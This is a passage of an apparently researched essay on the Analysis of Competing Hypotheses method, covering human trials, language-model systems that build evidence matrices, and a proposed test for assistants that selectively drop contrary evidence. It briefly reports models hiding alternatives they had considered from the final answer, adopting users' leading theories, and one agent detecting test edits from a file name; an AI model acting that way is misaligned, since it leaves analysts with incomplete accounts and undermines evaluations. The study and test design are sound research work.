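Cheikes and colleagues, of the MITRE Corporation and George Mason University, tried to repeat this result and test ACH as a remedy. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and randomly assigned half of the group to use ACH. Participants had to explain the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause has never been settled. A crew member might have rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device.

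Participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three theories after each round. The first two rounds favoured the ramming and sabotage theories and contained no evidence against any theory. The later rounds contained more evidence against ramming and sabotage than against friction, which, in the researchers' view, left friction as the best explanation.

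Both groups still gave ramming the most points at the end. Friction averaged 31.6 points in the ACH group and 28.5 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants might have read the evidence differently from the researchers, so their final choice is weak evidence of stubbornness.

The ratings of individual items are more informative. Participants who believed a theory more strongly tended to see more support for it in the next round. Only 14 of 984 ratings reversed an item's meaning. Participants mostly agreed on which theory an item supported but disagreed on how much it mattered. Some of that disagreement may be reasonable, because someone who knows about static electricity could favour friction from the start and also find later evidence about it more significant.

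Cheikes and colleagues measured the link between belief and later ratings as a correlation, where zero would mean no link. ACH made no significant difference overall, but it appeared to help people without experience:

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Former or current analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| No analytic experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

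The 0.77 is based on five people. The significance test treated each person's nine ratings as independent observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. The experienced analysts who worked without ACH showed little bias, so the method had little to correct.

Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) published an article with the same title in an engineering journal. It has the same four authors, design and main result as the earlier report, so the two almost certainly describe one experiment and should count as one.

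Cheikes and colleagues call the results of an even earlier test, by Air Force sergeant Robert Folker, mixed, because ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) described Folker's paper more favorably than those results support, as finding significant advantages for ACH over less formal approaches.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

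Dhami and colleagues ran the largest randomised trial on working analysts. The participants were fifty trainees at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half received a half-day of ACH training and used the method. The others worked as they liked and received the training afterwards.

The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up, and had 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Bayes' rule, treating the facts as independent, gives these probabilities:

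| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group correctly chose Conda, compared with 8 of the 24 in the untrained group. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

The population shares matter a lot here. Dividing each final probability by the tribe's share shows what the 12 facts support by themselves, and on that basis Conda and Acanda are almost level, at about a third each. Conda wins because it is six times as large. ACH has no step for using such information, and analysts trained in it were much less likely to do so:

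| What analysts did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic the items were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on an assumption | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The training clearly changed how the analysts worked, partly in ways Heuer wanted. But only five of the 25 trained analysts followed his rule of judging hypotheses by inconsistent evidence alone. Nineteen combined consistent and inconsistent evidence, as most of the untrained analysts did. The trial is therefore much better evidence of what happens when an organisation teaches ACH for half a day than of what the rule would achieve if everyone followed it.

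The same 50 analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), as summarised by Karvetski and Mandel, found that the ACH group's answers were less coherent and marginally less accurate. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. They averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the answers come from the same trial, so they don't count as a replication.

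ACH did improve one skill, judging which facts were useful. ACH users' ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. Among untrained analysts, the better judges of usefulness tended to be more accurate about the tribe, but among ACH users they were not. The scoring rule might explain the difference, since it gives analysts no way to convert a good judgment of a fact's usefulness into a probability, but the trial didn't test that.

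Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers helped more than the training. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Much of this gain came from making extreme answers more moderate, and the same arithmetic also reduced the error of random numbers. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers.

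### Trials with other people and other tasks

The tribes experiment gave participants exact percentages, which analysts seldom receive. Karvetski and Mandel instead gave 227 Canadian graduates evidence worded with terms such as "likely", along with a reliability grade for each informant, and asked them to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. People using ACH were no more coherent in their judgements than people using no particular method. ACH users also tended to treat uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side, much as language models did in the tests on simulated organisms. The study could not measure accuracy because there was no correct answer for any suspect.

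Karvetski and Mandel also cite Whitesmith, who found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. In a trial with 191 law students, both those who had learned ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias preferred questions that might clear the suspect. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

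*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers seven articles on six experiments and finds "little to no overall benefit" to judgement, with some possible harm. Mandel co-wrote the review and four of the seven articles, so the review isn't independent. But the MITRE, Whitesmith and law-student trials, which had no connection with him, also found no reliable benefit.

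Some of the same researchers published two further experiments in 2024, on narrower questions. The first tested the layout of the matrix on 161 staff and students at a British university. Each problem had two hypotheses and 12 items already marked as consistent or inconsistent. In one problem, people would choose the first hypothesis if they looked only at supporting evidence, and the second if they took account of contrary evidence. Among people who saw Heuer's layout, 62% chose the first hypothesis, compared with 67% of those who read ordinary text and 39% of those who saw a matrix with the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns. Reading along a row may make it easier to take in everything about one hypothesis. Nobody has yet shown that this layout helps with more hypotheses or longer lists of evidence.

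In the second experiment, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on similar problems. Two-thirds balanced the evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as Heuer's rule requires. Nearly all of those who balanced the evidence changed their answer when the credibility of the sources changed. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did so, although that group had just nine members.

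These results are compatible with the earlier evidence of bias. The Dutch analysts received items with the marks already filled in, while the bias in the 1989 and MITRE experiments arose in deciding how much each item should count. Analysts may combine their ratings fairly even if they were biased when they assigned them.

### The case for keeping the method

Supporters of ACH can reply that accuracy was never its only purpose. The National Academies describe structured methods as a way to document the reasoning behind a judgement and improve teamwork, as well as to avoid bias. With a completed matrix, two analysts can find the cell they disagree about, and a reviewer can see whether anyone considered the blood delivery. None of the trials measured how much this helps a reviewer, so they can't refute that benefit.

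However, the record is only useful if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion, and in the tribes trial 9 of 25 conclusions did not match the analyst's own matrix. A reviewer could at least spot such a mismatch, which would be impossible with an ordinary essay. There is less evidence on teamwork. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment with nine groups of three students who shared an ACH tool. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members began with similar views.

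It is fair to criticise the trials for their brief training, since Heuer expected analysts to absorb the method through practice. But intelligence services also give their own staff short courses, and Dhami and colleagues cite a study in which Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. A claim that ACH works only after years of practice would need evidence from people with that experience, and no trial has provided it.

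Supporters also object that the laboratory tasks were too small. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method which fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That doesn't follow, because the matrix is a memory aid and is most useful when there is too much to remember. The tribes task fitted on a few sheets of paper and listed all four hypotheses, so it barely tested the steps that ask analysts to think of alternatives and look for missing evidence. In the untrained group, 14 of the 25 also used part of the method, drawing a matrix with hypotheses in columns without being told to.

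The MITRE experiment used 60 items, which made it closer to real work, but it had only 24 participants. The six experiments in the review included about 70 intelligence analysts in total, and fewer than 40 of them used ACH. The claim in the American handbook that ACH has proved highly effective with large amounts of data is wrong, because nobody has shown this. But the experiments included too few analysts to rule out a benefit on large files.

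### What a model would inherit

A language model that copied ACH as analysts learn it would adopt a scoring rule designed for use by hand. Heuer's plus and minus signs spare a person from estimating and multiplying dozens of probabilities. A program can do the multiplication easily, so it has little reason to give the same minus sign to evidence that counts 20 to 1 against a hypothesis and evidence that counts 2 to 1 against it. A model that copied ACH would also leave out starting odds, count repeated reports more than once and favor vague hypotheses. Asking the model for probabilities would avoid the coarse marks, but it would have to estimate them, and its estimates would look just as precise when they were wrong.

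The earlier steps are more useful. In step 2, an assistant would have to work out the kind of predictions that models failed to work out in the simulated-organism experiments. In step 6, it would return to the original report on the blood delivery before relying on it. The trials on people are somewhat encouraging here, because training made analysts more likely to consider diagnosticity and test their assumptions, but those habits did not make their answers more accurate.

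The matrix also doesn't protect against bias in the person or program that fills it in. An assistant that already favours the exercise hypothesis might mark the blood delivery as consistent with A because large exercises need medical support. Neither hypothesis would then have a mark against it, and at step 4 the assistant would remove the blood delivery from the matrix because it no longer distinguished between them.

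## Competing-hypotheses matrices built with language models

A matrix with five hypotheses and sixty items of evidence has 300 cells, and anyone filling them in by hand may well start to rush. A language model can fill them in within minutes for very little money, and several research groups have built systems that use models for all or part of the task.

A typical system splits ACH into separate requests. It asks a model for a list of hypotheses, gathers the evidence, and then asks the model to rate how well each item fits each hypothesis, one pair at a time. An ordinary program adds up the ratings and shows the analyst the matrix. Separate requests keep the other evidence from influencing each rating. But a model that rates the blood delivery against the exercise hypothesis without seeing the nine other reports in the border file also misses anything relevant in them. One might mention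 that this army sends blood to all its large exercises, or come from the same informant as the report about the delivery.

### Scoring the border file

Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin, in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, turn the procedure into a formula. Their system, EMR-ACH, handles forecasting questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a company's earnings will beat, meet or miss expectations. A model first writes indicators, which are signs that the news should contain if one answer is right and another is wrong. For a question with two possible answers it writes eight. The program then retrieves ten news articles, and the model fills in two tables. One gives the influence of each indicator on each hypothesis, from −1 (strongly disconfirms) to +1 (strongly implies). The other gives the presence of each indicator in each article, from 0 to 1. The program scores each hypothesis as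 follows:

score = sum of (weight × presence × influence) over every indicator in every article

The weight represents an indicator's diagnosticity and is the variance of its influence across the hypotheses, so an indicator that influences them all equally gets a weight of zero.

In the border file, suppose the model decides that a blood delivery strongly disconfirms an exercise (A) and strongly implies an attack (B). Its influences are −1 and +1, which average 0 and each lie 1 away from that average, so the variance is 1. The nine weak reports share an indicator, say public rehearsals, that weakly implies an exercise (+0.5) and is neutral about an attack (0). Those two numbers each lie 0.25 from their average, so the weight is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. If each report clearly shows its indicator, the scores are:

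A: (9 × 0.0625 × 0.5) − (1 × 1 × 1) = −0.72

B: (9 × 0.0625 × 0) + (1 × 1 × 1) = 1

The attack hypothesis wins, as it should when the hypotheses start at even odds. This result depends on the weights. If every indicator had a weight of 1, A would score 3.5 and B would score 1.

The result also depends on a single cell. Suppose the article about the delivery is mostly about a regional hospital and mentions the blood in one line, so the model scores the blood's presence at 0.1. A then scores 0.18 and B scores 0.10, so the exercise hypothesis wins, as it does with any presence score below about 0.14. The matrix protects a contrary item only if the model fills in its cell correctly, and a reader can't tell from the score alone whether it is correct.

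The formula gives strong evidence too much weight relative to weak evidence. With two hypotheses, the lead that an indicator gives one over the other grows with the cube of the difference between its two influences, so halving the difference cuts the effect to an eighth. One blood delivery therefore counts as much as 64 of the weak reports, when by the likelihood ratios of 20 and 1.2 it should count as much as about 16. The exact figure depends on the numbers assigned to the five ratings, but the formula itself causes the imbalance. As a result, many weak reports may fail to outweigh a single strong report that they contradict, even when their combined likelihood ratio is larger.

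Two other kinds of contrary evidence get no score. An indicator that no article mentions has a presence of zero and drops out of the sum, even if its absence is evidence against a hypothesis, as when an army about to attack would surely have called up its reserves. A report that matches none of the indicators has no row, so if the model didn't include medical supplies among its eight indicators, the blood delivery is left out of the calculation. Writing indicators requires working out what each hypothesis predicts, and models failed at that step in the simulated-organism experiments.

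It is also unclear how independent the ratings are. Eight indicators, two hypotheses and ten articles make 96 cells, but Aperstein and colleagues estimate about 30 model calls per question for the basic version. The model presumably rates several cells in one call, so an early rating could influence later ones.

The May 2026 version also provides no evidence that the method works. Its results tables are blank, although its conclusion states that structured reasoning outperforms free-form reasoning on all three sets of questions. The paper cites the trial by Dhami and colleagues as showing that ACH reduces bias, but this overstates the result, since trained analysts did hardly better than untrained ones.

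The planned test sensibly concentrates on questions where events departed from the expected outcome, since a system can get the others right without reading anything. But the main measure requires the system to choose between "comply" and "surprise", and on those questions the answer is always "surprise". A system that always predicted a surprise would get a perfect score on this measure, so the results will mean little unless readers also look at the questions where nothing unusual happened.

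### Listing the hypotheses

Models seem to be good at thinking of explanations. For *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 988 scientific papers, accident investigations, reports on computer outages and company filings. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the results gave each model a chess-style rating.

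Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were rated above those taken from the original experts' documents, and a second judging model gave the same result. Human experts who judged 1,500 comparisons in three of the six subjects ranked the models and the original experts in nearly the same order. The comparison put the original experts at a disadvantage, because GPT-5.4 had extracted and reworded their hypotheses, and some of the documents had no stated hypotheses. Still, a model from early 2026 can evidently produce a respectable first list of hypotheses.

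Zhong and colleagues also gave the models a library of twelve techniques from intelligence analysis, including ACH, and let each model choose which to use. The effect varied widely by model. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 rating points, and the share of comparisons it won rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 points, and its share fell from 72% to 57%.

The effect of the techniques differed by subject, which the overall averages don't show. With the techniques, 11 of the 15 models had higher average ratings in the three investigative subjects (finance, computer operations and accidents), but 12 had lower average ratings in the three scientific subjects. Opus 4.6 lost between 75 and 129 points in each scientific subject but no more than 18 in any investigative one. The investigative tasks required several hypotheses and the scientific tasks just one, so techniques that generate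 alternatives may help only when the answer can include more than one. If so, they could still help analysts, who need alternatives. The experiment can't isolate ACH's contribution because the models combined it with eleven other techniques.

In the logs, some models also worked out several plausible explanations with the techniques and then left most of them out of the final answer, a failure the matrix is supposed to prevent. Zhong and colleagues call this candidate compression. They don't report how often it happened, but it means that readers may not see the alternatives even when the analysis in the log looks thorough.

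Models are much less likely than researchers to propose null hypotheses, which predict no effect, relationship or difference. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, took research puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They asked 26 models to propose as many hypotheses for each puzzle as the preprint's authors had, then used a text classifier to find the null hypotheses. The researchers had proposed a null in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the researchers had proposed a null, no model did. Giving the models more background or access to web search did not close the gap.

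Some of the difference may arise because the authors had information that no model could have, such as their own preliminary results. The reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as the authors' own, so a general lack of variety doesn't explain the difference. Bao and colleagues suspect the cause is the scientific literature, which contains few negative findings for models to learn from.

Omitting the null hypothesis matters more for some questions than for others. In the border file, the leading hypothesis is already close to a null, since an exercise means that nothing unusual is happening. In 2002, the neglected hypothesis about Iraq's nuclear programme was the null, and it was correct. A designer can partly fix the omission by having the software add a "no effect" or "no programme" column to every matrix. The model would still have to work out what evidence to expect if the null were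 true, such as what else a country without a nuclear programme might use high-strength aluminium tubes for.

A list drawn up at the start can also miss causes that only later evidence suggests. Marozzo and Liò (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, using a system that diagnoses mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults and 100 solved cases from technical forums. The system is given the user's first description of the problem, then generates questions. A second copy of the same model plays the user, answering from the original discussion without access to the solution. A third copy scores the diagnosis from 0 to 100, where 100 means the right component and the right kind of failure, and 75 means roughly the right subsystem.

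The best candidate on the system's list of causes scored 79.3 on average when the list stayed fixed, and 89.2 when the system could add a cause after an answer that pointed to one. For each addition, the system had to name a component and quote the answer that supported it. Heuer's fourth step, revising the hypotheses in light of the matrix, seems well worth automating. A longer list has more chances to include a good candidate by luck, but the final diagnoses also improved, from 76.5 to 79.2.

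### Asking for evidence against the leading hypothesis

One component of the same system looks for disconfirming evidence. Before the system interprets each answer from the opening interview, this component names an observation that would weaken the leading explanation. Suppose a water pump sometimes fails to start, and the leading explanation is a blocked pipe. Normal flow once the pump is running would count against a lasting blockage, so the component suggests asking about that. The suggestion does not count as evidence unless the user confirms it. Later, when two explanations compete, the component looks for a question whose answer would distinguish between them.

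Without this component, the average score fell from 79.2 to 74.0, one of the largest drops from removing any part of the system. The best candidate's score also fell, from 89.2 to 85.5, which suggests that questions designed to refute one cause also help identify others. This is the most direct evidence that a model can usefully perform the disconfirmation part of ACH. It is still limited, because Marozzo and Liò report no significance tests for the comparison and the full system's score has a margin of error of about five points either way.

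However, the system underreacts to strong evidence when it updates its hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a plausibility weight, and after every informative answer the program multiplies the weights by factors that reflect how well the answer fits each cause, then rescales them to add up to one. This resembles Bayes' rule, except that a single answer can change the odds between two causes by at most a factor of 2. The blood delivery should change the odds by a factor of 20, which would take five equally favourable answers under this rule.

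The limit keeps one mistaken or misleading answer from overturning a diagnosis. A similar limit could have helped the deep research agents that believed a single false article. But a fixed limit restricts the effect of a decisive fact as much as that of a false article. It does little harm in this system because the weights hardly affect the final choice. Removing the updates altogether reduced performance by less than one point.

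Other designers require counter-evidence. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the causes of software failures in Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. Several copies of Claude Sonnet 5 investigate each incident with different methods, such as tracing the code or building a tree of possible faults. They submit every hypothesis on a form, and the program rejects any form with an empty counter-evidence field.

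The model may fill in the field by stating that it found no evidence against the hypothesis. This is reasonable because some hypotheses have no evidence against them, and a stricter rule would encourage a model to invent some. But the program can then check only that the field isn't empty, and "none found" means little if the model didn't search properly. Security agents similarly dismissed real attacks after their log searches returned nothing. Seegers and colleagues did not test the system without the field, so the field's effect is unknown.

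They took a more promising approach to leading questions. Engineers often add their own theory when they report a failure, and an earlier single-agent version of the system tended to adopt it. The new system rewrites the report to include only the symptoms and gives the theory to just one copy of the model, which has to look for evidence for and against it.

In one of the 12 test incidents, a truck was supposed to stop at a dangerous ramp edge but in some runs drove onto it. The truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched off its search for impassable ground. The engineer who reported the failure had noticed the speeding and blamed the speed control. A single agent with the same model and tools as the new system offered three hypotheses, all based on the engineer's theory. In the new system, a copy of the model that was given the speeding observation but not the engineer's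 theory found the real cause.

In another incident, only the copy that had received the engineer's theory produced a hypothesis that both human experts rated fully correct. An assistant that deleted the user's theory would have missed that hypothesis. The system named a faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 of the 12 incidents, compared with 8 for the single agent. It typically cost $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. The two-incident difference could be due to luck. The extra money also paid for more analysis, so better isolation may not be the only cause of any real improvement.

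### Training a model to follow the procedure

The counter-evidence field raises the wider problem that a model can produce the form of ACH without the reasoning. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the procedure itself. The model received several answers to a multiple-choice question, treated them as competing hypotheses and gave a final answer. In the first stage of training, the researchers rewarded it for correct answers, correct formatting, and reasoning in which a program could recognise the steps of ACH. In the second stage, they gradually replaced the full instructions with simplified ones and based the reward on how closely the reasoning resembled ACH in meaning.

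The table gives the deciding model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question.

| Version | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Both stages of training | 65.2 |
| Plain prompt | 52.5 |
| Second stage only | 52.1 |
| First stage only | 49.4 |

The full training clearly helped, but the version trained only in the first stage, which checked most strictly whether the model followed ACH, did worst of all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that rigid adherence to the procedure makes it harder to apply to new questions, and that the model needs the second stage to become flexible. Much of the gain may instead have come from rewarding correct answers for longer. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a version trained in both stages without any reward for ACH, which the study doesn't include.

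Zhao and colleagues also tried ACH as a prompt for five existing models, without training. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 scored 69.0% when it answered alone, 71.2% when plainly asked to choose among its own earlier answers, and 64.2% with the ACH instructions. Across the five models, ACH averaged 48.0% and the plain request 48.6%. ACH did better on two easier tests, by about four and three percentage points, and weaker models than GPT-4 accounted for most of the gain.

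None of these tests resembles an analyst's work, because the questions come with no file of reports. The evidence in the matrix consists only of what the models recall and the arguments they generate, so a model can improve its score without being given any document that counts against its preferred answer. All of these models are also well out of date, and a current one might handle long instructions better. The results still show that a reasoning trace with all the right headings is a weak sign that the model weighed the evidence.

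### Choosing from the list

Including the correct hypothesis in the matrix does not help if the system then picks another. In Marozzo and Liò's tests, the full system's final diagnosis scored 79.2, while the best candidate it had considered would have scored 89.2. The gap was wider for a version of Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores and prunes many lines of reasoning. It considered 21 causes per case, and the best of them would have scored 84.0, but its final diagnoses averaged 61.5, below the 67.3 that the same model scored when it answered immediately without asking any questions.

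Part of the gap is unavoidable, because someone who knows the solution can always pick out the best candidate, even if the conversation never contained the fact that would have identified it. But some of the loss must come from poor choices, because removing the full system's selection procedure left the list of candidates unchanged and lowered the final score from 79.2 to 76.0. In that procedure, one part of the system reaches its own diagnosis without seeing the list of candidates. Another part can replace that diagnosis only by citing something the user said that favours a different component, and a separate check has to confirm the citation.

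The full system also scored 6.4 points higher than the best simpler method, in which a model asks questions and reasons freely. The advantage was similar when GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 ran the investigation. The system asked more questions than the simpler method, 5.2 on average instead of 3.7, so some of the improvement may come from having more information. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and graded the answers throughout, and its grades may differ from a mechanic's.

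In a small test of leading suggestions, Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong theory to the user's description in ten cases. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the system adopted the user's theory in two of the ten cases despite explicit instructions to treat such theories as guesses.

Systems that use several copies of a model often choose among hypotheses by agreement between the copies. Seegers and colleagues rank a hypothesis higher when more copies arrive at it, reasoning that independent methods have confirmed it. In eight of the nine incidents where at least one expert accepted a hypothesis, more than one copy had contributed to it. But for the truck at the ramp edge, only one copy had traced the failure to its real cause, and the system ranked that hypothesis third.

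Treating agreement among the copies as independent confirmation is like counting nine copies of a press release as nine reports. The copies run on one model and read one shared summary of the vehicle's data, so a shared blind spot can easily look like confirmation. A lone dissenting hypothesis is often wrong, and ranking it low is usually sensible. But it may rest on a single item that everyone else has overlooked, so an analyst would do well to read the whole list.

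### Letting the analyst edit the matrix

If a wrong cell can change the conclusion, the analyst must be able to find and correct it. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this. A model extracts claims, evidence, assumptions and objections from a set of documents. The analyst then enters two or more competing claims, and the system produces a matrix that marks each item as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each claim, with the most diagnostic items at the top. Every item links to its source passage, and the analyst can overrule any rating. The model can also propose changes to the argument, but they take effect only if the analyst accepts them.

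One of the worked examples asks whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The analyst enters "can" and "cannot" as rival claims and checks both against five public reports. Most of the evidence fits both claims, because it describes the country's current dependence on China and includes little about how fast new plants could open. A summary of the same reports could easily have made "cannot" look well supported. The matrix shows that the reports don't settle the question, and the analyst lists the developments that would, such as new processing plants reaching full production.

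In another example, the model labelled the items sensibly, but counting them would have given the wrong answer. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment, and the system finds sixteen items in favour and four against. Twelve of the sixteen come from mouse studies. The clinical trial found that tumours responded in 27.7% of patients given the combination and 36.0% of those given the existing treatment alone. The researcher discovers this by colouring the items by source, and then limits the claim to mice.

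The system also lets an analyst set aside an item of evidence and see how the conclusion changes, which is Heuer's sixth step. In a legal example, setting aside one official report removes half the support for a claim. A person could do the same on paper, but would seldom bother to redo the matrix for every doubtful source. Software has its clearest advantage in this kind of bookkeeping, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement about what the evidence means.

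Vink and colleagues wrote these examples themselves, choosing cases where an attentive analyst notices the problem. They also showed the system to four professionals, including a lawyer and an immunologist, in sessions of about an hour. The four found that it resembled their own work and liked being able to question one piece of an argument at a time. They also pointed out that it is not enough to know whether evidence supports or opposes a claim. The lawyer said that a ruling from a higher court outweighs more numerous rulings from lower ones, and the immunologist gave less credit to papers without peer review. Nobody measured whether people reached better conclusions with the matrix or caught more of the model's mistakes.

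GroundWork keeps the matrix readable by leaving out items that the model rates as neutral, which could defeat the matrix's purpose. If the model does not connect a delivery of blood to an army near a border with expected casualties, it will rate the delivery as neutral towards both an exercise and an attack, and GroundWork will leave out the row. The analyst can overrule that rating but will probably never see it. An analyst who moved undiagnostic items to a separate list by hand, as Heuer advised, would at least have read each one.

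## How to test an assistant for selective loss

An experimenter can test for selective loss by planting evidence in a case file, giving the file to the assistant and checking which planted items appear in its output. This can reveal missing rows that an analyst couldn't detect from the matrix alone. Researchers have already built most of the parts of such a test for other purposes.

### Planting matched pairs

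The planted items come in pairs, one supporting the favoured hypothesis and one opposing it. In the border file, the delivery of blood counts 20 to 1 against an exercise. Its partner could be an order for trains to take the tanks home on Friday, if that order counts 20 to 1 for an exercise. The two reports should be equally long, come from equally reliable sources and appear equally early in the file.

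Because the planted reports cancel out, the nine weak reports still put the probability of an exercise at 84%. A summary that drops both planted reports leaves its reader at 84% too. If it drops only the blood, the reader ends at 99%, and if it drops only the trains, at about 20%. The test measures whether the assistant tends to drop the same side:

selective loss = omission rate for contrary items − omission rate for supporting items

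An assistant that omits 40% of contrary items and 30% of supporting ones has a selective loss of 10 percentage points.

*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, in which 17 language models and compression programs shortened texts of about 3,100 tokens, or roughly 2,300 words. In one set of texts, some viewpoints had long supporting passages, while equally important ones appeared in a single planted sentence. On science questions, GPT-5.4-mini kept every viewpoint in 60.3% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45.5%, although the prompt asked for distinct perspectives. These results can't show selective loss, because the texts had no favoured hypothesis and a case failed if any viewpoint was missing.

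Man and colleagues also presented pairs of evidence chains in both orders. Three models kept the earlier chain more often in eight of nine comparisons, by 2.5 to 10.6 points. Position alone can create a 10-point gap, so each planted item should appear early in half the files and late in the other half.

Diagnosticity is harder to match because somebody has to judge it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures an item's weight by how far it moves a model's stated probability. The unit is the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 20 to 1 is 13 decibans and 1.2 to 1 is 0.8. Human experts could rate planted items the same way, giving a probability after each one. The assistant under test shouldn't do the rating, because if it undervalued contrary evidence, the experimenter would plant stronger contrary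 items, which could hide the bias.

The raters also need written criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), models graded how much details in medical consultations mattered. Without a rubric, two models agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement). With a rubric, kappa was 0.66, though the graders and some of the details were different.

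### Swapping the favoured hypothesis

An assistant might drop medical details whatever they support. To rule this out, the experimenter makes a second version of the file in which the nine weak reports favour an attack. The planted reports stay the same, word for word, but the blood now supports the favoured hypothesis and the trains oppose it. Suppose the assistant produces these omission rates:

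| Favoured hypothesis | Blood omitted | Trains omitted | Contrary minus supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Attack | 35% | 35% | 0 points |

Across both versions, the assistant omits 40% of contrary items and 30% of supporting ones, a selective loss of 10 percentage points. The exercise version alone would have given 20 points, because this assistant also omits the blood evidence more often than the train evidence, whichever side each supports.

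An assistant might favour the hypothesis that most reports support, or the one the user mentions. The experimenter can distinguish these two tendencies by asking about an exercise in some runs, asking about an attack in others, and using a neutral question for comparison.

The assistant must not be able to tell that the evidence was edited. While developing their altered-evidence tests, Zhang and Li found that one agent had worked out an edit from a file name left in the data. The planted fact must also appear only once. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their clinical notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of their attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed their checks. Adding a new fact is easier than removing an old one, but the experimenter still has to confirm that no other document in the file implies it.

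### How many items the test needs

If p and q are the two omission rates and m is their average, the standard formula for the number of independent items in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Distinguishing 40% from 30% requires 356 items in each group. Even then, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a measured difference of zero would not rule out a selective loss of 5 points.

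Smaller differences take far more items to detect. Telling 40% from 36% takes about 2,300 in each group, and real differences may be that small. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 Swiss court decisions, either with no role or as a judge, a prosecutor or an attorney for one side. They subtracted the share of unfavourable facts that a summary included from the share of favourable ones, as in the calculation of selective loss. In criminal cases, summaries written as a defence attorney leaned towards the defence by 1.2 or 4.1 points, depending on which model did the scoring. Summaries written with no role leaned further, by 4.7 or 4.8 points, and experts' summaries on a law blog leaned by the same 1.2 or 4.1, so the attorney role doesn't explain the lean. Cho and colleagues also didn't match the facts for importance,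 so the lean may not be selective loss.

Pairing can reduce the number of reports the test needs. Each planted report appears in both versions of its file, so the experimenter can compare its two outcomes. The saving depends on how often those outcomes differ. If they are unrelated, they will differ in 46% of pairs, and the test needs about 359 reports, each used twice. That is the same number of observations as before, but half as many reports to write. If the wording of a report largely determines whether it survives, the outcomes might differ in only 30% of pairs, and 234 reports would be enough.

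Comparing the blood with the trains in a single summary could have the opposite effect, because keeping one may push out the other under a tight length limit. If the outcomes differ in 60% of pairs, the test needs about 469 pairs.

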